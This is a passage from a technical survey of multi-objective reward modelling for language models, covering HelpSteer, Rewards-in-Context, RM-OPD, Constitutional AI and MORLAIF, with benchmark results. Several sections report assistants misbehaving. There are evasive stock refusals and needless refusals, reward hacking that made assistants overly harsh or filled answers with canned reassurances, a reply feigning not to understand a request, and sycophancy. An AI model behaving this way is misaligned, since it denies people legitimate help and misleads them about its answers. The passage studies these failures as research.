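OASST's ratings for creativity and humour don't help much in judging whether a summary is correct. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), also at NVIDIA, therefore had people rate 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They decided against using GPT-4's ratings, which they found hard to trust without human checks. OpenAI's terms also forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models.

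The team rescaled four of OASST's ratings (quality, humour, toxicity and creativity) to the same 0 to 4 range and merged the two datasets, which gave nine attributes. No human had rated any answer on all nine, so the training presumably masked the missing ratings. The team used Llama 2 13B with one regression head per attribute and found that it worked better than a language model that writes ratings as text. One likely reason is that squared error penalises a prediction of 0 more than a prediction of 3 when the true rating is 4. When a model learns to write ratings as digits, its loss depends only on the probability it gave the right digit, so it can get the same penalty for either mistake.

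This model then rated the OASST conversations, which were the only ones used to train a 70-billion-parameter assistant. HelpSteer's only contribution to the assistant's training data was five columns of pseudo-labels on those conversations, so leaving columns out shows fairly cleanly what they added. TruthfulQA, in the last column below, measures how much probability a model gives to true answers.

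| Ratings in the prompt | MT-Bench (out of 10) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.29 | 0.493 |
| Four OASST attributes | 6.90 | 0.539 |
| Five HelpSteer attributes | 7.36 | 0.556 |
| All nine | 7.54 | 0.561 |

Adding the five transferred attributes raised the MT-Bench score by 0.64 points over OASST's own attributes alone. This is clearer evidence that filling in missing labels helps than anything in the original SteerLM results. Leaving out only correctness lowered the score to 6.92. An assistant trained with reinforcement learning on HH-RLHF scored 7.21 and took five times as much compute. The team dropped SteerLM's fourth step because it helped so little.

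### Rewards-in-Context

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) scored every example with reward models that other people had published, each for a single objective, rather than training their own.

| Data | Objective | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 160,000 prompts with answers | harmless | `gpt2-large-harmless-reward_model` |
| | helpful | `gpt2-large-helpful-reward_model` |
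| | humorous | `humor-no-humor` |
| 14,900 Reddit posts with summaries | preferred (first version) | `gpt2_reward_summarization` |
| | preferred (second version) | `reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2` |
| | faithful to the post | `bart-faithful-summary-detector` |

The team standardized each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, rounded them to one decimal place and wrote them after the prompt. They then trained Llama 2 7B to produce the answer from the prompt and scores, with the same loss as SteerLM's third step.

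Few answers in the original data score well on two objectives at once, so a second stage generates more of them. The assistant writes 20,000 answers with the target score set to the maximum for every objective except one, which gets a random target. The reward models score these answers, and the team discards any that fall below the 70th percentile on all objectives. The team then trains the assistant on the remaining answers with their actual scores.

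In use, the user gives a weight w_k to each of N objectives, and a fixed rule turns the weights into target scores:

$$R_k = \begin{cases} r_k^{max} & \text{if } w_k \ge 1/N \\ r_k^{min} + N w_k\,(r_k^{max}-r_k^{min}) & \text{if } w_k < 1/N \end{cases}$$

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first target is the maximum and the second is 60% of the way up its range. The range in the experiments was roughly −4 to 4, so the prompt would contain 4 and 0.8. If scores followed a bell curve, only about five of the 160,000 training answers would reach 4 on a given objective, so the assistant has to extrapolate to meet that target.

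Yang and colleagues drew trade-off curves by varying the weights and plotting the average score on one objective against the average on the other, using 2,000 test prompts. A curve further out means higher scores on both objectives. They tested harmless against helpful, humorous against helpful, and each of the two versions of "preferred" against faithful. Rewards-in-Context had the outermost curve on all four pairs. They compared it with multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains a separate assistant on each weighted sum of scores, and Rewarded Soups, which trains one assistant per objective and averages their parameters.

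Computing costs for the harmless and helpful pair also favoured it:

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Multi-objective reinforcement learning, five weightings | 1,477.1 |
| Rewarded Soups | 622.7 |
| Rewards-in-Context, two rounds of new answers | 153.2 |
| Rewards-in-Context, original data only | 54.0 |

Much of the 90% saving over multi-objective reinforcement learning comes from using one assistant for every weighting. A single run of reinforcement learning took about 295 hours, and a developer who needs only one fixed weighting would save about half of that.

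Rewards-in-Context failed when two objectives rose and fell together. Changing the weights produced no clear trade-off between two preference models whose scores correlated at 0.60, or between verbosity and complexity, which correlated at 0.35. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant followed only one of the two scores. Many useful objectives, such as helpfulness and correctness, correlate more strongly than either of these pairs.

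### Scorer errors go straight into the assistant

SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context both train the assistant directly on the filled-in scores. Neither trains a second reward model on these scores, a step that could average out the scorer's errors before they reach the assistant.

A reward model trained on noisy ratings with squared error predicts roughly the average rating of similar answers. An assistant trained on answers marked "quality 9" instead learns to reproduce the mix of answers with that mark. If a tenth of those are bad answers that the scorer overrated at random, an assistant that imitates its data well will write bad answers about a tenth of the time when prompted for quality 9. SteerLM's attribute model averages out errors in the human ratings, but no later step averages out the attribute model's own errors. A second reward model trained on its scores would reduce the random errors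 but not the systematic ones.

Training directly on the scores also has the advantage that a rare flaw in the scorer does less damage than it would in reinforcement learning, because the assistant imitates existing answers instead of searching for whatever scores highest. Training on the assistant's own high-scoring answers brings back some of that search. Imitation can also be unstable. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a reimplementation of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and reached a very high perplexity, which means that a language model assigned its text low probability. The reimplementation was trained differently from the original, so this result is weak evidence about NVIDIA's own models.

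### Scales that don't match

Rescaling OASST's ratings to run from 0 to 4 only aligns the ends of their scale with HelpSteer's. OASST's quality ratings average 2.57 and HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings average 2.79, which could be because HelpSteer has better answers or more generous raters. Keeping quality and helpfulness as separate attributes avoids having to decide which explanation is right. ArmoRM later kept its near-duplicate attributes separate too.

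Yang and colleagues standardised their scores, which makes them relative to a dataset. A harmlessness score of 1 means that an answer is one standard deviation safer than the average answer in HH-RLHF. If most answers there were dangerous, an answer with a score of 1 might be dangerous too.

Reward models trained on pairs cause a further problem because the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the zero point of the scores. As Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*, that zero point can differ from one prompt to the next. A reward model could add 5 points to its score for every answer to a medical question without changing its training loss. Standardising over all prompts leaves this arbitrary offset in the label. If the downloaded preference models learned from pairs, as is usual, some of the "helpful" score in a prompt reflects the question rather than the answer. Comparing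 several answers to each prompt would remove the offset, but those answers would have to be generated.

The range of scores can also differ widely between reward models. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), one Bradley-Terry model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. Regression models typically stayed within the 0 to 4 scale of their training ratings, where each number has a stated meaning.

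### Text unlike the scorer's training data

HelpSteer's prompts average 2,492 characters, because many include a document to summarise or search, while OASST's average 398. HelpSteer's answers also all come from one 43-billion-parameter model. The scorer therefore learned to rate correctness on one kind of text and was then used on another. The gain on MT-Bench suggests that its ratings were still useful, but it doesn't show whether a human rater would have given the OASST answers the same correctness scores.

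The datasets behind these scorers also produced fairly weak reward models. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 70B model on each dataset separately. The model trained on OASST scored 79.1 on RewardBench, and the one trained on the first HelpSteer scored 66.1 overall and 54.9 on reasoning, barely above guessing. The scorer for the nine attributes was a smaller and older model, so its ratings of code and mathematics were probably poor.

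Rewards-in-Context adds another distribution shift in its second stage, where the reward models score answers that an assistant wrote to reach extreme targets. These answers may look unlike anything in the reward models' training data.

### Evaluating with the labelling model

The trade-off curves for Rewards-in-Context plot average scores from the same reward models that produced the labels. If the harmlessness model overrates evasive answers, the assistant learns to be evasive and the curve moves outward.

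The sample answers suggest that something like this happened. When a user asks how to get a job as a bank teller under a fake identity, the assistant recommends a fake driver's licence and birth certificate if all the weight is on helpfulness, and claims not to understand the question if all the weight is on harmlessness. The second reply is harmless, but most people would probably prefer a plain refusal. The scores are more reliable for comparing methods than for judging any one method, since all the methods optimised the same reward models. However, the reinforcement learning baselines were penalised for drifting from their starting model and Rewards-in-Context was not, which may explain part of its lead.

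HelpSteer has better evidence because its evaluations used sources that did not supply the training labels. GPT-4 judged the MT-Bench responses, TruthfulQA has a fixed answer key, and human judges preferred the SteerLM assistant to the one trained with reinforcement learning in 62.9% of comparisons.

A shared labeller can distort a test even when different teams built the reward model and the test. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on RewardBench's difficult chat questions. Their model trailed by 0.8 to 2.2 points on questions where humans had decided the right answers, and by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had decided them. Skywork's training data included pairs that GPT-4 had judged, so its lead may partly reflect agreement with GPT-4's preferences. The two groups of questions also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

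### What NVIDIA does instead

SteerLM now serves mainly as a baseline, for example in *Steerable by Design* (2026). Later work on HelpSteer focused on better human labels. For HelpSteer2, at least three people rated each answer, and the team and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), partly because the team removed the answers on which raters disagreed most. Llama 3 70B scored 66.1 with HelpSteer and 88.8 with HelpSteer2, which has only 21,362 answers. The new answers also came from stronger and more varied models, so cleaner labels may not explain the whole gain.

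The separate attributes turned out to matter less than the quality of the labels. Correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94 in HelpSteer2. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4. When rating the answers, the annotators had also chosen the better of each pair, with a strength m from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). The team trained on these choices and weighted the loss by their strength:

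$$\mathcal{L} = -m\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Training the helpfulness model on these pairs gave a score of 93.7, and a further adjustment of the parameters raised it to 94.1. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 55.7 to 85.0 on Arena Hard, a test judged by GPT-4 Turbo. NVIDIA had thus returned to training the assistant with a reward model instead of directly on the labels.

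Since 2025 that reward model has been generative. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, as a judge. NVIDIA's stated reason is that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce reward hacking. The training data combine HelpSteer3, human votes from a public comparison site and a synthetic safety set, so people supply the labels for general helpfulness, while safety, the scarcer objective, still relies on synthetic data.

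This reverses a finding from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where models that wrote a justification before their verdict scored 88.1 and those that gave only the verdict scored 90.0. Those earlier models learned to copy justifications that people had written for fewer than 7,000 pairs. Reinforcement learning instead lets a model find reasoning that works for it. Model size probably matters too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar models did better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters. The scalar models gained little up to 70 billion, while the generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

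The newer designs also avoid some of the problems with filled-in scores. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt. For each pair, it discusses the answers' strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. Scores therefore never have to be comparable between prompts, but the method takes more computing time, since 16 answers would need 120 comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives the judge written principles, which NVIDIA uses to guide the assistant on safety and on questions about its identity. A developer can then add an objective by describing it instead of filling in a column of scores, though the judge still has to apply the description correctly. *RLBFF* (2025) uses a related format in which the judge answers yes or no and the reward depends on the probabilities of the two words.

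Training with a generative judge can still make an assistant worse. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained assistants with 4-billion-parameter judges and scored the assistants on a separate "gold" scale. With a judge specially trained to reason before its verdict, the assistant's score peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. With an off-the-shelf judge of the same kind, the score at step 460 was 542.

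## Combining single-domain reward models into one: RM-OPD

NVIDIA trains its generative judge on preference data from several domains at once. Su and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and the social media company Xiaohongshu, found that a judge trained on mixed domains was weaker than separate judges trained for mathematics, code and safety. Their method, RM-OPD (reward modeling via on-policy distillation), trains the three judges separately and then merges them into one student model. They published it as a preprint in October 2026, and nobody else appears to have replicated it yet.

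All three domains had labels from the start, so RM-OPD shows how to combine single-task reward models that already work, not how to find labels for an objective that has none.

### Why mixed training costs accuracy

In each training example, the reward model reads a request and two answers, writes a critique and gives a verdict. For mixed training, the team pooled the examples from all domains and used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. It samples several judgments of the same example and makes the ones with the correct verdict more probable. The model then minimises a weighted sum of the domains' losses, with weight w_i for domain i. If g_i is the gradient of that domain's loss, one training step of size η changes that loss by about

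$$\Delta L_i \approx -\eta\Big(w_i\,g_i\cdot g_i+\sum_{j\neq i} w_j\,g_i\cdot g_j\Big)$$

The first term always lowers the loss. The other terms raise it when another domain's gradient points the opposite way, which makes the inner product negative. Suppose safety and mathematics each have a weight of 0.5, with gradients (1, 0) for safety and (−3, 1) for mathematics. Their inner product is −3. The mathematics loss falls by 3.5η, but the safety loss rises by η. The combined loss still falls, so training continues while the model gets worse at judging safety.

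Su and colleagues support this account with the RewardBench accuracies (%) of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each row adds a domain to the training data.

| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.89 | 86.58 | 86.79 |
| Mathematics | 68.92 | 96.42 | 91.57 |
| Mathematics and code | 67.97 | 93.96 | 93.39 |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.16 | 92.62 | 93.80 |

Mathematics accuracy fell by 3.8 points, or 17 of the test's 447 questions, as the other two domains were added to the training data. The largest fall in safety, 2.97 points, came when the training data contained only mathematics, so it can't be due to a conflict between domains trained together. The final model scores well above the untrained one in every domain.

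Mixed training harms assistants in a similar way. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports that it left a model clearly behind single-domain training in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and less so in code. It is harder to establish whether opposing gradients are the cause. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) found that the gradients for mathematics and general questions were almost at right angles over the whole model, so their inner product was close to zero. Yet when a model was trained on one domain after another, its mathematics score fell from 66.5 to 57.7 after the later stages. The paper located the conflict in particular parts of the network. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) also found that conflict varied widely between parts. The equation remains correct, but the inner product over all parameters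 can be close to zero even when training on one domain harms another.

### Grading a judgment token by token

RM-OPD first trains one teacher per domain with GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts and penalising bad formatting. The team then freezes the teachers and starts the student afresh from the same base model. The student writes eight judgments of each example, and the teacher for that example's domain grades every token (a word or part of a word). The aim is to minimise the reverse KL divergence between the student's probabilities p for the next token and the teacher's probabilities q:

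$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens v and is zero when the two distributions agree. It is called "reverse" because the terms are weighted by the student's probabilities, while ordinary distillation uses the teacher's. Because the student writes the text, it also trains on situations that a good teacher would rarely get into, such as having to continue after a mistake.

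The teacher only needs to return its probability for the token j_t that the student wrote. The training signal is then a log-ratio, which the team limits to between −10 and 10:

$$a_t=\log q(j_t)-\log p(j_t)$$

Suppose an answer factorises r² + rs + s² as (r + s)², which is a mistake, and the student's critique has reached the words "this step is". The probabilities for the next word might be:

| Next word | Student | Mathematics teacher | Log-ratio |
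|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 |
| wrong | 0.30 | 0.75 | +0.92 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

If the student wrote "correct", the signal is −1.39, which makes that word less probable in this position. If it wrote "wrong", the signal is positive and makes that word more probable. The average signal, weighted by how often the student would write each word, is −0.56. The KL divergence is the negative of this average, 0.56.

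The teacher thus supplies several thousand numbers for a typical judgment, while a soft label supplies one per pair. The student never trains directly on the preference labels. The team used those labels to train the teachers and, during distillation, only to monitor the student's verdicts.

The method comes from work on assistants. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) merged specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering into one student, which closed 91% to 95% of the gap between its starting point and each specialist. According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), developers have since used this kind of distillation for DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and several other leading models.

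Ma and colleagues also replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger outside model. The student's score fell from 51.5% to 45.6% on one competition test and from 65.3% to 51.6% on another. The outside model gave low probability to much of what the student wrote, so most of the signal was negative. A developer who wants to merge reward models this way probably has to train them from the student's own base model. Downloading other people's published models, as Yang and colleagues did for Rewards-in-Context, is unlikely to work.

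### Domain weights and written criteria

Su and colleagues draw the same number of examples from each domain, but the judgments differ in length. Mathematics accounts for 63.3% of the tokens the student writes, code for 22.0% and safety for 14.8%. In a loss averaged over tokens, mathematics would therefore count more than four times as much as safety. RM-OPD corrects this by multiplying each signal by the domain's target share divided by its actual share:

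$$\kappa_d=\frac{1/3}{n_d/N}$$

Here n_d is the number of tokens from domain d and N is the total. With the shares above, the weights are 0.53 for mathematics, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety. The team computes them within small batches of only a few judgments each. In a batch with no safety judgments, safety gets none of the total weight instead of a third, so the balance is only approximate.

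Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, found a more extreme imbalance when merging assistants. Instruction following made up 20% of the prompts but only 1% of the tokens, because its answers are short. Giving each domain an equal share of the tokens raised the average score by 1.17 points, almost entirely through better instruction following. The teachers rarely contradicted each other. Their highest and lowest probabilities differed by more than a factor of 2.7 on only 0.6% of tokens, and removing the most disputed tokens from training made the student worse. When one domain seems to undo another, the cause may therefore sometimes be that the weaker domain gets too little training.

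RM-OPD can also give the teacher a short list of written criteria for each domain, though this step is optional. For mathematics, the teacher should solve the problem before comparing the answers. For code, it should trace both programs on edge cases, and for safety, it should not assume that a refusal is the safer answer. The student writes its judgment without seeing these criteria, but the teacher's probabilities reflect them, so the student learns to judge as if it had read them.

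### What the experiments found

The training set has 74,086 labelled pairs, about 25,000 per domain. Most of the mathematics pairs come from problems whose answers a program can check. The safety pairs include harmless requests that sound dangerous, to discourage the judge from favouring needless refusals. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter base models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before it answers. The tests have 35,184 questions in 16 subsets drawn from eight benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy over the subsets, in percent.

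| Model | Qwen-based | DeepSeek-based |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.31 | 63.08 |
| Mixed training | 71.45 | 72.72 |
| RM-OPD student | 75.41 | 76.06 |
| Three teachers, each in its own domain | 77.41 | 75.11 |

The student beat mixed training by 4.0 points with one base model and 3.3 with the other. A developer who knows the domain of every request could instead keep the three teachers and send each request to the right one. With Qwen, this would be 2.0 points more accurate than the student but would require running three models.

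To test for interference, the team tracked the DeepSeek-based model's average accuracy on four mathematics tests as it added training domains. Adding code did not reduce this average under either method. Adding safety as well reduced it by 2.96 points with mixed training and by 0.97 with RM-OPD.

One result from the same experiment makes this difference less certain. When mathematics is the only domain, mixed training amounts to the procedure that produced the mathematics teacher, so the two should score about the same. But mixed training reached 83.9% and the teacher 86.9%. The two runs may have differed in length, or chance may play a large part. This unexplained 3-point gap is as large as the drop that the team attributes to interference.

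Using separate teachers doesn't in principle remove interference, because all the updates still change the same student and the gradient expression still applies. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged teachers for assistants in the same way in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*. Mathematics and code combined well, but combining medicine with either of them left medical accuracy lower than training on the medical teacher's signal alone. They then ran the other domain's teacher on the same text and weakened updates where the two teachers' signals conflicted, which raised medical accuracy by 5.6 to 8.8 points.

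Distillation may still limit the damage because its signal depends on how far the student is from the teacher. When safety updates undo some of what the student learned about mathematics, the log-ratios on mathematics grow and push the student back toward the teacher. A reward for correct verdicts changes only once the student starts getting verdicts wrong.

The next table shows how much the reweighting contributes. It covers the DeepSeek-based model on 12 of the 16 subsets, four per domain.

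| Model | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 86.91 | 74.05 | 76.38 | 79.11 |
| Mixed training | 81.76 | 71.75 | 75.15 | 76.22 |
| RM-OPD | 86.02 | 73.85 | 78.60 | 79.49 |
| RM-OPD without reweighting | 86.11 | 70.42 | 76.13 | 77.55 |

Without reweighting, code lost 3.4 points and safety lost 2.5, while mathematics hardly changed. Much of the loss in code came from JudgeBench, where the difference was 7 of 73 questions. The average loss on the other three code tests was 1.4 points.

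The written criteria raised the average score by 1.70 points, with the largest gain in safety. They also made judgments about a quarter longer, from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens on average, so the student may have improved partly by checking more.

Reweighting and the written criteria could account for RM-OPD's whole 3.27-point lead over mixed training, since they contribute 1.94 and 1.70 points. If the two effects add up, distillation without either would score about 75.9, slightly below mixed training. Gao and colleagues also found that plain distillation from several teachers scored below mixed training for assistants, at 28.1 against 29.0. The mixed baseline in the RM-OPD experiments had neither addition, so a fairer test would give it balanced domains and written criteria too.

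### Whether the student surpasses its teachers

Su and colleagues claim a "teacher-surpassing" effect. The table compares each student with its teachers on all eight benchmarks, averaging scores across the domains within each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Qwen teachers | Qwen student | DeepSeek teachers | DeepSeek student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 72.58 | 71.64 | 81.34 | 81.31 |
| RewardBench | 91.98 | 91.47 | 91.72 | 91.61 |
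| RewardBench 2 | 73.76 | 69.05 | 70.6 | 74.73 |
| JudgeBench | 69.71 | 69.29 | 75.36 | 73.14 |
| RMB | 82.53 | 79.29 | 72.35 | 74.57 |
| RMB, best of several answers | 70.63 | 65.32 | 53.82 | 56.98 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.91 | 72.12 | 67.34 | 68.12 |
| Themis (code) | 80.72 | 79.22 | 70.98 | 71.27 |

The DeepSeek-based student leads on five of the eight benchmarks, and the Qwen-based student on one. The contrast is clearest on RewardBench 2, where the DeepSeek-based student scores about 4 points above its teachers and the Qwen-based student scores almost 5 points below its own. The claim therefore holds for one base model on some tests, not for the method in general.

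Most of the DeepSeek-based student's lead comes from safety, where its teacher was weak. Even the model from mixed training beat that teacher on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 and both RMB tests. A student that also learns from mathematics and code can more easily outperform such a weak specialist.

The comparison is also uneven because the teachers had the criteria when they graded the student but not when they were tested. Subtracting the 1.70 points that the criteria added lowers the student's average on the 12 subsets to 77.8, below the teachers' 79.1. Testing the teachers with the criteria would show whether the student had learned to judge better than they do.

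Plain distillation only trains a student to match its teacher, so there is little reason to expect such an effect from it. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) merged specialist assistants and found that only a modified method consistently produced a student better than all of them. That method exaggerates the teacher's changes from a reference model, which pushes the student past the teacher.

### Errors and domains without a teacher

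A teacher that is confidently wrong passes its error to the student at every token of the critique. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a teacher can give high probability to a plausible but incorrect solution and low probability to a correct one that takes an unfamiliar route. Su and colleagues could have caught some of these cases, because every training pair has a label that shows whether the verdict was right, but they don't use this information when training the student.

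One of the paper's examples also shows that a correct verdict can follow faulty reasoning. The task is to write a program that returns the product of a number's odd digits, or 0 if there are none. One answer wrongly returns 0 whenever the product is 1. The student noticed this bug for the input 1 and chose the other answer, but its critique also claimed that the faulty program handles 11 correctly, when it returns 0 there too.

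The student had no teacher for chat or writing, so the tests in those areas are the closest the experiments come to an objective without labels. On ordinary chat questions from RM-Bench, the student scored 60.98%, the untrained model 59.43% and the model from mixed training 58.14%. RM-OPD thus avoided the small loss from mixed training, but learning from three specialist teachers raised the chat score only 1.6 points above the untrained model's.

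On writing, the student scored higher than mixed training when the better text had to beat every alternative, by 5.3 points on creative writing and 6.8 on professional content. When the better text had to beat just one alternative, mixed training did better on creative writing, with 67.72% to the student's 64.96%.

RM-OPD also leaves gaps between its own domains. It sends each example to one teacher based on its source dataset, so a request for code that could help a hacker goes only to the code teacher. The safety teacher could also score that answer, which would fill an empty cell in the table of objectives.

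## Language models as labellers where people have not labelled: Constitutional AI, MORLAIF and PrefPalette

RM-OPD needed labelled data to train each of its teachers. When an objective has no labels, a developer can instead describe it in words and have a general language model label data using that description. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this for harmlessness in 2022.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had human labels for harmlessness from earlier work, but crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies, so the assistant often answered sensitive questions with a stock refusal. The team wanted it to engage and explain its objections. Human labels for that behaviour would have required a new round of labelling, but a language model could produce them once given new instructions.

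### Labelling harmlessness from written principles

The team collected 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them and a language model wrote the rest. An assistant then wrote two answers to each prompt. The team had already trained this assistant on revised answers, which a model trained only to be helpful had produced by criticising and rewriting its own harmful replies.

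A second language model, the labeller, then compared the two answers. Its input contained a few worked examples, the conversation, one written principle and the answers marked (A) and (B), in that order, and ended with "The answer is:". The team wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, and drew one at random for each comparison. In one, they asked which answer was less harmful and told the labeller to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. Drawing principles at random produced a more robust reward model than using the same one throughout, probably because if the labeller interprets one principle oddly, this affects only about a sixteenth of the labels.

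The labeller didn't have to write anything. The team took the probabilities it gave to the two options and rescaled them to add up to one:

$$q=\frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

If the labeller gives A a probability of 0.45 and B 0.15, the soft label for A is 0.75. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly accurate, as they also found on their own test questions.

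They also tried letting the labeller reason step by step before choosing. The labeller usually named the better answer in its reasoning, so the probability that followed was close to 0% or 100% even for difficult comparisons. An assistant trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. The team therefore clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more.

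This narrow range could help because, with the soft Bradley-Terry loss, a label of 0.99 pushes the two scores about eleven times as far apart as a label of 0.6. With clamping, a slightly more harmless response gets only a little more reward. Clamping also discards information, because nearly every label becomes exactly 0.4 or 0.6 and no longer shows how close the comparison was.

Constitutional AI trained its reward model, which it calls a preference model, on these 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The model has a single output, so it isn't a multi-objective reward model. Each comparison is labelled for only one objective. How much harmlessness counts against helpfulness therefore depends on the mix of data and on the clamping, and a developer can't adjust it after training by changing a weight.

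### Helpfulness and harmlessness after training

Crowdworkers talked to pairs of assistants and chose the better answer at each step. The team converted their 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness into Elo ratings, which express the chance of winning a comparison. At 52 billion parameters, the assistants trained on harmlessness labels from a model were clearly more harmless than those trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They were also less harmful at any given level of helpfulness, and they were almost never evasive. Letting the labelling model reason first made the assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

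The comparison was biased against the human labels, though. The crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were harmless. The workers who had supplied the training labels had simply chosen the more harmless answer, so their labels reflected the standard that Anthropic was trying to replace. The assistants trained on human labels also started as plain language models, while the others had already learned from the revised answers. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can apply a new standard without new human labels for it, but not that its labels would work better than human ones collected under the same standard.

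Training for too long led to reward hacking. Some assistants became overly harsh, and others added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to provocative prompts.

One likely cause is that the assistant's answers drift from the kind the reward model was trained on. Bai and colleagues suggest labelling fresh answers as training proceeds, which is practical when people don't have to do the labelling. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), some later work drops the separate reward model and has a language model score the answers during reinforcement learning.

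### One reward model per principle

A principle that asks for a wise, ethical, polite and friendly answer combines at least four qualities. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, separated them. His method, MORLAIF, uses principles such as factuality, toxicity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), empathy and conciseness. He says there are 12 principles but lists 13.

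An assistant wrote pairs of answers to prompts from HH-RLHF. For each principle, GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the better answer "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives". Every pair therefore had a label for every principle, but all the labels came from the same model. Williams then trained a separate reward model on the labels for each principle. He built the reward models as adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to one shared model. He found that they did as well as full models and together used no more memory than a single reward model.

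Williams tested seven ways to combine the scores into one reward. In principle they can rank answers very differently. Suppose one answer scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on three principles and another scores 0.6 on all of them:

| Rule | Uneven answer | Even answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average minus the variance of the scores | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.60 |
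| Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The other two rules were a softened version of the lowest score and the lower third of the scores. For the average, he also fitted a weight for each principle to human preference data, so this version used some human labels.

The main baseline followed Constitutional AI's procedure, training a single reward model on labels made using principles from Anthropic's list. A second baseline trained 12 reward models on those general labels and combined them with the same rules. It was meant to separate the effect of using many models from the effect of splitting the objective.

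All the rules predicted people's choices in HH-RLHF about equally well, and better than the single reward model did. Combined reward models built on GPT-2-medium slightly outperformed a single reward model built on Llama 2 7B, which has about 20 times as many parameters.

Williams then had crowdworkers compare assistants based on Llama 2 7B, in conversations averaging 5.2 turns. To guard against workers using chatbots, he disabled pasting, set a riddle that language models tended to get wrong, and discarded about 13% of the data as probably machine-written. In 4,238 comparisons, people preferred the MORLAIF assistant to the single-objective one by a large margin. In another 4,281 comparisons, an assistant trained with the small GPT-2-medium reward models did about as well as the single-objective one.

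GPT-4-Turbo also judged the assistants. MORLAIF beat the single-objective baseline at every size, but by less as the models grew, and Williams warns that the method may help less at the scale of leading models. For Llama 2 7B, GPT-4-Turbo chose MORLAIF about as often as people either chose it or called a tie. This looks like a bias toward MORLAIF, though Williams takes it as a sign that GPT-4-Turbo is a reasonable substitute for people. GPT-4-Turbo could not declare a tie. If people chose MORLAIF 50% of the time and called 20% of comparisons ties, splitting the ties evenly would give MORLAIF a win rate of 60%, but GPT-4-Turbo would give it 70%.

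The win rates compare MORLAIF with the single reward model, not with the group of 12 general ones, so some of the advantage could come from averaging out the random errors of many models.

Changing how the scores were combined made no measurable difference to the trained assistants either, although Williams tested this only with GPT-2-medium and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. One possible reason is that some of the principles' labels were strongly correlated. If a good answer tends to score well on everything, the average, the median and the lowest score will usually rank the same answer highest.

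Sycophancy correlated only weakly with the other principles and was the only one with a negative weight in the fit to human choices, which means people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic answer. A developer who disagrees with that preference can set the weight to zero or make it positive. This slightly lowers agreement with the human data, which may be an improvement here. Constitutional AI uses a single score, so the same change would require new labels.

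### Labels made by rewriting

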